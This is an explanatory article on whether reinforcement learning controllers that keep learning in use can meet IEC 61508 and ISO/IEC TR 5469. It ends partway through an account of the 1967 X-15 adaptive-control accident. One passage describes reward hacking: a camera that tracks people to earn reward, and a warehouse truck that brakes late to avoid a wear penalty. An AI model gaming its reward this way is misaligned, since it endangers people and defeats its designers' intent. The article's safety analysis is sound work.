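# Reinforcement learning controllers that keep learning in use: can they meet functional safety standards?

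## What functional safety requires and what changes when a controller keeps learning

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. For example, a boiler may shut down when its pressure gets too high, or a press may stop when a hand crosses a light beam. Manufacturers in many industries follow IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or a sector standard derived from it. They have to show, with documents and test results, that their systems keep the risk of injury acceptably low. The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in 2010. The 61508 Association, an industry body that takes part in the revision, expects the third in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

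In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. The learning usually ends before the controller is installed. Some controllers keep learning while they run the equipment, so the evidence gathered before release may no longer describe how they behave.

### Harm, risk and the safe state

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical reprint of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, sets out the basic terms, which come from IEC 61508. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe machine may still carry some risk.

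*Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), illustrates the terms with a washing machine. The rotating drum and the water are hazards. The hazardous event is the door opening while the machine runs, and the consequences range from a wet floor to crushed fingers. A safety function deals with one such event by bringing the equipment to a safe state or keeping it there. A safe state is a condition in which the risk is acceptable. For the washing machine, the safety function could be a lock that keeps the door closed until the drum has stopped, and the stopped drum is the safe state.

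The washing machine also has an ordinary control system, which turns the drum and heats the water. Safety functions are added for situations that the control system cannot handle or has caused. But in many machines and in railway signalling, as Lundteigen points out, safety depends on control functions that run all the time, and those fall under functional safety too. A learning controller could do ordinary control or safety work, which is why ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades an AI component by how directly it affects a safety function (its usage level) and by how far existing safety methods can handle it (its technology class).

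### Four grades of reliability

The more risk a safety function must remove, the more reliable it has to be. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for this reliability, and SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level applies to a particular safety function, not to a whole machine.

The measure of reliability depends on the demand rate, which is how often the equipment enters a condition where the safety function must act. If demands average less than one a year, engineers use the probability that the function fails when needed. If they average one or more a year, or if the function works continuously, engineers use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

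| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A function with a failure probability of 0.005 per demand falls in the SIL 2 band and fails, on average, once in 200 demands. If a demand comes once a year, the function fails to prevent the hazardous event at a rate of 1 × 0.005 per year, or once in 200 years.

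The upper edge of the hourly band for SIL 1, 10⁻⁵, means one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. For SIL 4, the upper edge means one in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) accepts no target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system, because its drafters think relatively complex systems cannot at present do better. Some industries consider even SIL 4 unrealistic and rule it out, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

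### Worn parts and built-in mistakes

Nobody can watch a device for 11,400 years, but engineers can estimate a hardware failure rate by observing many devices for less time. Ron Bell, a former chair of the IEC's working group on functional safety, describes random hardware failures in the ILO Encyclopaedia as physical faults, for instance from wear and tear, that occur randomly in time. No one knows when a given relay will fail, even if the failure rate for relays is known. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by Exida, a certification company, that a manufacturer should have 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications before relying on field experience. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate those hours, and a software or hardware upgrade in the meantime can make the data invalid.

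Bell's other category is the systematic fault, a mistake in the specification or design. A systematic failure has a definite cause and goes away only with a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation. Software bugs are the usual example. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, describes them as existing faults that produce a failure when the input data activate them. A program does not wear out, but if it mishandles a certain combination of inputs, it will do so every time, and a backup computer running the same program will fail too.

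The IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures cannot, in general, be quantified. A developer may still claim the target failure rate for a safety function after meeting all the requirements of the standard, and the requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults are based on industrial experience and judgement. The developer can therefore claim the 10⁻⁷ in a safety argument for software because they did the prescribed work, although no one has measured that rate. The claim is only as strong as the connection between that work and the program that ends up running.

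Some evidence supports the attention given to specification and change. *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examines incidents in which control systems failed. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of 34 of them. Inadequate specification was the most common, at 44%, followed by changes made after commissioning, when the system was already in service, at 20%. Design and implementation accounted for 15%, and operation and maintenance for another 15%. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, although HSE still considered its findings valid in 2003.

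### The life cycle and the procedure for changes

IEC 61508 divides the required work into a safety life cycle of sixteen phases, from the first concept to decommissioning. Engineers analyse the hazards, decide which safety functions the equipment needs and at what SIL, and record the result in a specification that they refer to in later work. Verification checks the output of a phase against its input requirements. Validation checks whether the finished system performs as required.

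Independent people then have to assess the work. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, reproduces the minimum levels of independence. An independent person is enough at SIL 1, but at SIL 4 the standard highly recommends an independent organisation with separate management and resources. The guide also quotes an informal scale of rigour from the standard. The lowest grade covers field trials and black-box tests that rely on judgement, the middle grade covers tests with objective criteria such as coverage metrics, and the highest covers systematic reasoning such as formal proof. The lowest grade can be enough for SIL 1 and SIL 2, while SIL 4 calls for the highest available.

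A modification sends the developer back into the cycle. Before making it, someone has to carry out an impact analysis to determine how changing one function or component will affect the others and other systems. The standards give little guidance on how to do this. *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, by Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, proposes a procedure. The developer traces which code, documents, tests and earlier analyses the change affects, assesses the risks of making the change and of not making it, brings in people who know the affected parts, and decides which verification and validation to repeat. The impact analysis report is one of the main inputs for the assessor, and inadequate reports have delayed products by months and even years.

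Even small changes must go through the modification procedure. Lundteigen notes that a new setpoint, which is a single number in a program, may require the owner to revise the hazard and risk assessment. The 61508 Association (2023) expects the developer to record the justification, approval and details of every modification. The procedure assumes that somebody proposes a change and that the running system stays as it is while others examine the proposal.

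### A small controller that learns

A controller might keep the water in a tank at 60°C by setting the power of a heater. The state is the information the controller uses, such as the temperature and the rate at which people draw water. The action is the heater power. After each step the controller receives a number, the reward, which its designer has defined. Here the reward could be minus the number of degrees between the water temperature and 60°C, so the highest reward is zero. The policy is the rule that turns the state into an action.

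Full power at 59 degrees earns a good reward now and may overshoot a minute later, so the controller needs some measure of the longer run. That is the value of a state *s* under a policy π. In the notation of Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, it is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from s and following π

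The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Many current methods simultaneously learn a policy, called the actor, and an estimate of how much each action is worth in each state, called the critic. Suppose the critic values half power at −10 when the temperature is 58 degrees. The controller applies half power, receives a reward of −2 and reaches 59 degrees, where the critic values the next action at −5. With γ = 0.9, this experience suggests a value of −2 + 0.9 × (−5) = −6.5, so the learning algorithm raises the old estimate part of the way towards −6.5. If half power now has a higher estimated value than the alternatives at 58 degrees, the algorithm makes the actor more likely to choose it. In deep reinforcement learning, the actor and critic are both neural networks, and the algorithm updates them by slightly adjusting all their parameters.

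The controller also has to explore. If it always took the action it currently estimates to be best, it would learn nothing about the others, so the designer adds some randomness to its choices. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a building it could harm someone taking a shower. Vernade and colleagues warn that the usual algorithms aim for a good final policy and do not ensure good behaviour during learning. Even if the designer includes safety in the reward, the controller may still violate it while learning. They also point to a growing literature on methods that guarantee certain constraints during learning.

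### Frozen, retrained and still learning

The term "learning controller" covers arrangements that need very different safety evidence. Suppose the maker of the tank controller trains it in a simulator and installs it in 500 buildings.

A controller is frozen if its parameters stay as they were at release. All 500 copies then have the same policy, so whatever the maker has shown about that policy applies to each of them. The policy may be hard to analyse because it came from machine learning, but it does not change.

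The maker might instead collect data from the buildings, retrain the policy offline and release it again every spring. Each release is a modification in the ordinary sense. It may be expensive, because retraining can change the behaviour everywhere at once, but it produces a definite new version, with time to examine it before anyone depends on it.

With online learning, each controller changes its parameters while in use, based on the data it collects. After a month, each of the 500 buildings has a different policy, and nobody has tested any of them.

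A controller may need to keep learning because a frozen policy can fail when conditions change. Vernade and colleagues show this with the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. A standard actor-critic algorithm learned to make it run after about 200,000 steps. They then deployed the finished policy and, partway through, halved the damping in all the joints, as lubrication might. Performance dropped drastically because the policy kept applying torques suited to stiffer joints.

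### Tuning a few gains and training a network

Controllers that adjust themselves are older than deep learning. Adaptive control dates from the 1960s, and in its classical form it changes a handful of numbers inside a structure that the engineer has chosen. Vernade and colleagues give an example with three of them. The control signal is

u = k_r·r + k_θ·θ + k_θ̇·θ̇

where r is the target position, θ the actual position and θ̇ the speed. The three k's, the gains, determine how strongly the controller reacts to each. The engineer also writes down a reference model, a description of how the system ought to respond. The controller then adjusts each gain according to the gap between the actual and the desired response and to the signal which that gain multiplies. When friction in the example falls by a factor of a hundred, the gains shift quickly and the system goes on following its target.

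The way the designer derives this adjustment rule matters for safety. The designer chooses the rule so that a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that combines the tracking error with the error in the gains, does not grow. The resulting argument covers the adjustment itself, including gain values that no one has tried. It rests on assumptions, chiefly that some setting of the gains would reproduce the desired response, and engineers have had to add measures against disturbances and unmodelled behaviour.

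A large neural network trained by an actor-critic method offers nothing comparable. Its parameters have no individual physical meaning, and its updates rely heavily on heuristics. The critic's estimates can diverge, and the widely used algorithms have no guarantee against this. Control theorists want a mathematical certificate, while reinforcement learning researchers typically count a good benchmark result as success. On the rigour scale in IEC 61508, a benchmark score is much closer to a field trial than to a formal proof.

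The two approaches can work together. In the Half-Cheetah experiment, a frozen learned policy chose target angles for the joints, while a small adaptive controller beneath it retuned only the reaction to joint speed. The robot ran well again after the change in damping. However, this result required altering the adjustment rule in a way that gave up the theoretical guarantees, and the test covered one kind of change in one simulator.

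### Evidence about a policy that has moved on

Suppose the developer of a controller has shown that its policy π₀ causes a dangerous failure less than once in ten million hours. If the controller then learns and its policy becomes π₁, the tests of π₀ don't cover the new policy. π₁ may behave almost identically, but the developer has to show that separately, because a small change in parameters can make a stable feedback loop unstable, and many small changes add up to a large one. The introduction to ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) states that continuous improvement undermines verification and validation, as the behaviour "progressively moves away" from what the developer rigorously tested.

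Even if the controller is improving on average, evidence about π₀ may not give a pessimistic estimate for π₁. According to the same introduction, learning from what happens most often can push a model towards an optimum, but it can also overemphasise common data at the expense of rare and critical conditions. As the tank controller learns from long periods of normal operation, its average reward goes up, but its response to a stuck valve, the kind of fault that safety functions exist to handle, may get worse without any sign of this in the score.

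The modification procedure does not help either. In the actor-critic method above, the parameters change at every step, sometimes several times. A run of a million steps, the length of the Half-Cheetah training, produces roughly a million policies, too many to write an impact analysis for each. Testing each policy afresh would multiply the test hours by the same number. The evidence would have to cover every policy that the controller could learn, as proofs in adaptive control try to do, or cover another component, such as a safety filter that overrides the learner's action before it leads out of a set of provably safe states.

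### What opacity and an open environment add

Opacity is a separate problem from change. An engineer can read and limit the three gains of an adaptive controller even though they change constantly, but can learn almost nothing from the parameters of a neural network, even a frozen one. Lundteigen observes that an AI system's specification is implicit in its training data, and that nobody can review its functionality the way they review conventional code. Without an explicit specification, engineers have little to verify the system against. They face this difficulty once for a frozen network. If the network also learns online, they can't do the impact analysis either, because it begins by tracing which functions a change affects, and a learning step may alter all the parameters and so the response to any input.

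An unpredictable environment can cause problems even for a controller that is fixed and perfectly readable. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) defines an open environment as one where some scenarios, objects and events are unanticipated, which makes it impractical to write a complete specification at design time. The paper's example is road traffic, with its unexpected pedestrians, erratic drivers and sudden changes in weather. Only a short list of things can go wrong with the water tank, but the developer of a pavement delivery robot cannot write a complete specification or test every situation.

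Hess and colleagues also list data drift as a challenge, in which conditions change over time until the system meets situations that its training data did not contain. Drift weakens the case for freezing the policy, because test evidence becomes outdated even for a frozen controller when its operating conditions no longer match those tested. Online learning might keep the controller suited to its surroundings, but the safety argument would then also have to account for changes in the controller itself.

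## How IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 classify a learning controller

IEC 61508 has no chapter on learning controllers, so developers have to work out how the standard classifies them from Part 3, which covers software. Part 3's annexes list techniques and grade each one by safety integrity level (SIL). Table A.2, on software architecture, has rows for artificial intelligence and dynamic reconfiguration, but experts disagree about what the AI row covers. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, has a table that directly addresses learning in use.

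### Two rows in Table A.2

The two rows have the same grades.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | no recommendation either way | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | no recommendation either way | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |

The full name of the AI row suggests a narrow subject. Part 7 of the standard explains the technique, and Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker, quotes its statement that AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way". The same clause covers predicting and correcting faults, according to *AI at work* (2021), a paper on technical standards and workplace AI. The technique is a program that detects when part of a system has gone wrong and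 works out a remedy, which is different from a neural network that calculates how hard to brake.

Experts disagree about how much the AI row in Table A.2 covers. *AI at work* and *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) apply it to error or fault correction. The Analog Devices post and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) apply it to AI in general, and Lundteigen goes further and writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. The narrower reading fits the wording better, because the words "fault correction" would be unnecessary if the row covered all AI. It also fits the neighbouring rows, which cover other ways of coping with faults, such as error-detecting codes and graceful degradation.

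Even if the narrow reading exempts a controller from the row, its developer still lacks a method that the standard accepts. Table C.2 lists properties that a software architecture should have, and AI makes several of them harder to achieve, including freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a testable design. A network that brakes a vehicle raises the same difficulties as one that corrects faults. Lundteigen argues that predictability matters because unexpected behaviour from a safety system can cause confusion and make a dangerous situation worse. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a 2022 article from a German commission on occupational safety and standardization, found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508.

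The row on dynamic reconfiguration matters more for online learning. IEC 61508 uses the term for software that rearranges itself on the remaining hardware after a part fails, but *Safety design concepts* and Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) both treat repeated learning as a case of it. The annex gives the example of a robot whose weights change through its own learning, and contrasts this with regular updates, which go through a managed process. On that interpretation, the row covers any online-learning controller, whatever its job, but not a frozen network. According to the annex, both rows are under review for future editions of IEC 61508.

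### What "not recommended" requires

A grade of "not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Lundteigen describes it as strong advice against using a technique, though a developer may still use the technique with a justification. The industrial automation manufacturer Omron adds in its knowledge base that the developer should give detailed reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. A team that wants online learning in a SIL 2 function therefore has to explain early in the project how it will make up for the lost predictability and testability, and the assessor has to accept the explanation. The standard offers no replacement technique for the team to cite, which may be why Lundteigen describes AI as not permitted.

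At SIL 1 nobody has to justify the choice of AI, but the rest of the standard still applies. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors lists several requirements that are awkward for a learning controller. Where data determine how a program behaves, the developer has to state the permitted range of the parameters and their authorised combinations. The design must protect operational parameters against unauthorised changes. The developer also has to keep master copies of released software and data, and be able to rebuild earlier versions.

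An engineer could specify ranges and combinations for the three gains of an adaptive controller, but nobody can list the authorised combinations of 100,000 network weights. Approving the learning rule instead would work only if someone had shown that every set of weights it can produce is safe.

*Foreseeing the Impact* describes the standards for railway software, the process industry and machinery as equally rigid about AI.

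### The classification table in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The table below combines the usage levels and technology classes of ISO/IEC TR 5469. The last column gives that document's footnotes on learning.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | Existing safety concepts | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known | Offline only |
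| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automated decisions (for example, diagnostics) | Existing safety concepts | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known | Offline only |
| B1 | Only in development; the resulting function can decide automatically | Existing safety concepts | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known | Offline only |
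| B2 | Only in development; the resulting function cannot decide automatically | Existing safety concepts | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known | Offline only |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | Existing safety concepts | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known | Offline only |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Existing safety concepts | Existing safety concepts | Existing safety concepts | Online possible |

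A component belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards. Examples are simple linear functions with parameters set by hand, and learned parameters that engineers have analysed and verified. At levels A1 through C, a Class I component needs only the risk reduction concepts in those standards.

Class II components meet some of the existing standards' requirements, and additional methods can cover the rest. The cells in that column specify an "appropriate set of requirements", which the developer has to assemble for each use from the existing standards and from TR 5469's chapters on risk factors, testing, architecture and processes. For Class III, ISO/IEC TR 5469 identifies no known methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently, so the cells from A1 to C contain no set of requirements that a developer could follow.

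One component can contain elements of different classes. The libraries that run a neural network are ordinary software and belong to Class I, while the network itself more likely belongs to Class II or III.

The B levels cover AI as a design tool. If a team uses reinforcement learning to choose the constants of a conventional braking program, the learner is used only in the laboratory and the product contains only the constants. Level C includes AI that provides extra protection and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable, but even this AI has to learn offline. At level D, segregation and control of the AI component's behaviour keep it from affecting the safety function, so its class makes no difference and the safety engineer does not need to understand how it works internally.

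The limit on learning depends only on the usage level, so read literally, it also applies to Class I. TR 5469 counts linear functions as AI models, so an adaptive controller with three gains and a stability proof would have to stop adapting at level A1, just like a large neural network.

Other passages are hard to reconcile with a rule that allows only offline learning. Under Clause 8.2, systems that change their own behaviour should be considered "very carefully" before use at levels A to C, which implies that some might be acceptable. Annex A includes "explicitly planned continuous changes" among the events that change planning should foresee, and suggests defining a protocol for changing the model.

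The table is not binding, because it is an example in an informative report that contains no requirements. It can still be influential, because courts and other organisations take even informative documents as guidance on the state of professional practice, as Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect certification bodies to ask for technical reports as well as full standards.

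### A braking controller in two positions

A driverless warehouse truck might use a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to set the braking force, based on the truck's speed, its load and the grip of the floor. The network continues learning while the truck is in use.

Suppose first that this network is the safety function and has to stop the truck in time when a laser scanner detects a person in the way. The network is then part of a safety-related system and makes its decisions automatically, so its usage level is A1. Its class depends on whether the developer can find additional methods that, together with the existing standards, establish the necessary properties. That may be possible for a frozen network with such a narrow task, which would put it in Class II. It is much harder for a network that keeps changing, so Class III seems more likely.

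Level A1 allows only offline learning, so a controller at that level cannot keep learning in use, whatever its class. The maker can either freeze the network and try to assemble the extra requirements for Class II, or build the safety function without AI.

Now suppose that the network handles only everyday braking, and a separate, conventional system triggers an emergency stop when the scanner detects somebody. The learner is then outside the safety function, and the maker would like to place it at level D. But according to The 61508 Association's guide, IEC 61508-3 treats all the software as safety-related unless the developer can show that the two systems are independent, which includes separating their memory, processor time, and inputs and outputs. A learning update takes a lot of computation. If it delayed the emergency program by half a second on a shared processor, a truck moving at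 two metres per second would travel another metre before braking.

Separate processors solve that problem, but the learner can still affect the safety function through the truck. If it learns to brake late, the emergency system has to act more often. Such a change in the demand rate is the report's example of an indirect effect, which puts the learner at level C, where online learning is again ruled out. Heavy everyday use could also wear out the brakes that the emergency stop depends on. To argue for level D, the maker would have to limit what the learner can do, perhaps with a fixed speed limit near people and a separate emergency brake.

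### Reasons for restricting learning in use

The report's central reason is that continuous improvement moves a controller away from the behaviour its developer tested. This applies to any online learner. Clauses 8 and 9 add more specific reasons.

The specification may be vague or missing. The report gives the example of a safety goal to detect all pedestrians on the road, which leaves the developer to define every case, including a person in a wheelchair. A safety function's definition depends on its specification, so when the specification is vague, even the tolerable level of safety is unclear. For the truck, the reward largely replaces a written specification.

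Protective measures are also difficult to separate in a neural network. In conventional safety software, engineers match each hazard with a measure and test the measures individually. Adding training data to teach a network about one hazard may change its response to others, and an online learner adds such data every day. A week of wet floors might teach the truck to brake gently, and it could then brake too gently on a dry ramp.

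Testing is also less informative for learned models than for conventional software. Engineers normally design some tests from the description of the problem and others from the structure of the program. In conventional software, the program's structure partly matches the problem's, which makes testing efficient. Most learned models lack this match, so engineers learn little from covering more of the network's structure about which situations it can handle.

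Besides data drift, the report describes concept drift, in which the right response to the same input changes. For example, a system might use a sensor to judge whether an operator is far enough from a machine. If the factory speeds up the machine, the old distance is no longer safe, although the sensor readings look the same.

A learner may also collect reward without doing what its designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The report describes a camera system, rewarded for detecting people, that follows them around and misses events elsewhere. The truck could do something similar if its reward included a penalty for wear on its own brakes. It could reduce this penalty by braking late and leaving the hard stops to the emergency brake. The suggested remedies include an independent system that checks whether the learner earned its reward by doing what was intended.

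If the designer enforces safety rules during exploration, the controller collects little data about unsafe situations. For example, it can't learn from experience how a truck skids if the truck never skids. If the designer relaxes the rules, the controller might try weak braking with somebody in front of the truck. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns specifically about systems that explore at random while controlling the parameters of a dangerous process.

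Not all of these reasons justify separating offline from online learning. Vague specifications, entangled measures and weak tests are also problems for a frozen network, and drift is, if anything, a reason to update the controller. The argument against learning in use rests mainly on exploration near people and on untested changes. Reward hacking strengthens this argument, because a developer has a chance to catch a frozen policy exploiting its reward before release, whereas an online learner may only learn to do so years later.

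### Ladkin's objection about feedback

Ladkin argues that ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not fit adaptive controllers because it treats AI as a store of knowledge that ordinary software consults, for example to check whether a medical scan looks normal. An adaptive controller sends commands to brakes or engines, so wrong commands can cause harm directly, and it may revise itself after sensors report how the equipment responded. Ladkin concludes that electrotechnical standards have not adequately addressed the functional safety of adaptive controllers and that ISO/IEC TR 5469 will not change this.

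Part of the argument depends on wording that differs from the published text. Ladkin quotes a passage about an algorithm that draws information from a model, while clause 8.1.2 as published describes a model and its parameters. Ladkin also stresses that the algorithm's output is a prediction, though the quoted passage gives prediction only as an example.

According to a note on the diagram of an AI system in ISO/IEC TR 5469, the diagram omits the feedback loops of systems "tightly bound into decision loops" or able to change the real-world situation. A reinforcement learning controller is such a system. The report describes the dangers well but gives developers very little method for justifying a controller that learns in use.

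### The successor to the report and the next edition of IEC 61508

ISO and IEC are developing a successor to TR 5469 in several parts, ISO/IEC TS 22440. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, part 1 will provide the requirements, and developers are to use it together with the functional safety standards that apply to their product. Part 3 will contain examples. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group from the committees for AI and for functional safety is writing the specification.

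The work is not finished. Genorma, an online catalogue of standards, lists part 1 as a new project in May 2024. The project page of Serbia's standards institute gives 11 April 2026 as the closing date of the ballot on the committee draft of part 3 and lists no later stage. National standards bodies comment on a committee draft before it is final, so its content can still change.

Neither public scope mentions a limit to offline learning or the removal of that limit, so the question of online learning remains open. Both scopes cover the same three uses as the technical report: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a development tool. BSI's description of what AI can do includes adaptive learning, but this does not indicate what a developer may put into a safety function.

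It is also unclear how IEC 61508 itself will treat AI. KAN reported in 2022 that there were no plans to cover AI in the revision then under way. The technical report, published two years later, describes the rows on AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration as under review, in line with the joint group's work. The grades may therefore change in the third edition, expected in early 2027. But a new grade alone would not help an online learner much, because the requirements to analyse each modification and control every version of the software would also have to accommodate a program that modifies itself.

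### Road vehicles, railways and the IET's guidance

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, did not mention AI, and experts drew opposite conclusions from this. *Foreseeing the Impact* calls ISO 26262 the only safety standard that allows AI, because it does not advise against AI. The Analog Devices post argues that IEC 61508 should in theory apply where ISO 26262 has no guidance.

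ISO (2024) has since published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety for road vehicles. It includes conformity requirements, so a manufacturer can claim to meet it, which is impossible with an informative report. It also covers how to apply ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems. ISO 26262's change procedure therefore applies, and under it engineers analyse a modification before they make it. A car whose braking policy changed on every journey would face the same obstacle as under IEC 61508.

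iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, would acknowledge the potential of AI in areas that are not safety-critical and give examples. It would also explain that the standard's table of techniques is primarily for safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. In the terms of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the draft is more open to AI at levels B and D and does not change the treatment of level A.

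In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, expects developers to use alternative safety arguments to fill the gap between the methods used to build AI and those in conventional safety standards. The document has no table of permitted combinations. Ten "pillars of assurance", including hazard analysis, data, security, human factors and maintenance, are meant to support these arguments.

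This is less restrictive than a footnote that allows only offline learning, but the IET still sets demanding conditions. It recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. It wants developers to apply configuration management to data and AI algorithms throughout the system's life, and users to operate the system only in validated environments and contexts. Either condition would be hard to meet for an online learner in an open environment. The IET covers online and offline learning in less than a page, and warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

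### How much the restriction costs

The case for caution is strongest for safety functions that rarely have to act. An emergency stop that is needed less than once a year has almost no real emergencies to learn from, and learning from normal operation could make it worse. Freezing such a function gives up very little and keeps the running program the same as the one that was tested.

Developers also have an alternative for handling slow changes. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig propose adding two components to a safety system that contains AI. One monitors the AI's inputs and outputs for drift, outliers and falling performance. The other retrains the AI offline, and the retrained version is verified before it replaces the old one. A human supervises both. The truck's maker could issue a new version every few months as tyres wear or a warehouse changes its flooring.

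Critics object that the standards exclude useful safety measures along with dangerous ones, and *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) makes this objection about machine learning in general. Autonomous mobile robots commonly depend on learned functions, and developers have fewer ways to make them safe if they cannot use machine learning for safety-relevant behaviour. The paper traces the problem to the practice of determining a SIL and then looking up the measures for it, which hardly suits AI. It proposes that developers instead argue in an assurance case that their chosen measures are sufficient for the particular system. Discussions with experts from industry, accident insurers and standardization bodies gave a first impression of whether this is feasible, but did not show that such an argument would succeed for a controller that changes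 in use.

Lundteigen also acknowledges that training may contribute to safety by letting an AI system handle more situations than its designers first encountered. A frozen policy, by contrast, may stop the truck too late after its brakes have changed.

Offline retraining can deal with slow changes such as tyre wear, but it comes too late for sudden ones, such as oil on the floor or a brake that loses half its force. Sudden changes require either a fixed controller with enough margin for the worst conditions or one that adapts within seconds. If the adaptive controller has a few gains with known limits and a proof that covers every value they can take, its designer can answer the main objection to untested changes, but the footnote in ISO/IEC TR 5469 would still exclude it from levels A1 to C.

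## The X-15 accident of 1967 and NASA's later adaptive flight controllers

A controller with a few adjustable gains is much easier to analyse than a neural network, but it can still fail dangerously. On 15 November 1967 the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Its flight control system, the MH-96, continually adjusted one gain for each axis of rotation. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

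### How the MH-96 set its gain

A B-52 released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. The X-15 then climbed under rocket power, sometimes to more than 350,000 feet, and glided back to land. Its control surfaces worked well in dense air but hardly at all at the top of the climb, where small rockets called reaction controls turned the aircraft. No single gain suits both conditions, so engineers usually use gain scheduling, in which the controller looks up its gain in a table by measured speed and altitude. The MH-96 needed no such table, and its designers did not need to know the aerodynamics accurately.

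NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the method. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation, and a simple model turned this command into a desired response. Leaving out the filters, the system then calculated

correction to the control surface = K × (desired rate − actual rate)

A higher gain K makes the aircraft follow the command more closely, until the control loop starts to oscillate. The MH-96 kept K near the value where this happens. A filter picked out oscillations at the frequency where instability would begin, and the system compared their amplitude with a fixed reference. It lowered K when the amplitude was above the reference and raised K when it was below.

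The rule assumed that the amplitude showed how close the loop was to instability. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes two ways this assumption failed. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements also produce signals at the filtered frequency, so K could fall even though the loop was stable. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, so that K rose past the critical value and the loop became unstable.

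NASA found that the gain deviated from its critical value on every flight, usually without consequences. But on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the pitch axis was using all the available control. One of these incidents began with a fairly modest pitch command.

The adaptive system's hardware had only two persistent failures in 65 flights. Engineers estimated a mean time between failures of 200 hours, twice that of the fixed-gain system in the other X-15s. Pilots also preferred the adaptive system outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. But an average flight lasted about 12 minutes after release, so the 65 flights provided only about 13 hours of experience. An estimate based on component failures also does not cover systematic faults, as IEC 61508 defines them, such as a rule that sets the wrong gain under certain conditions.

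### The last flight

The times below come from Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | An electric motor in a wing-tip experiment starts arcing, which disturbs the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes |
| 1 min 33 s | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, exceeds the specified bank angles, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
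| 2 min 58 s | Adams switches to manual reaction controls |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The control surfaces begin to oscillate |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft starts to break up |

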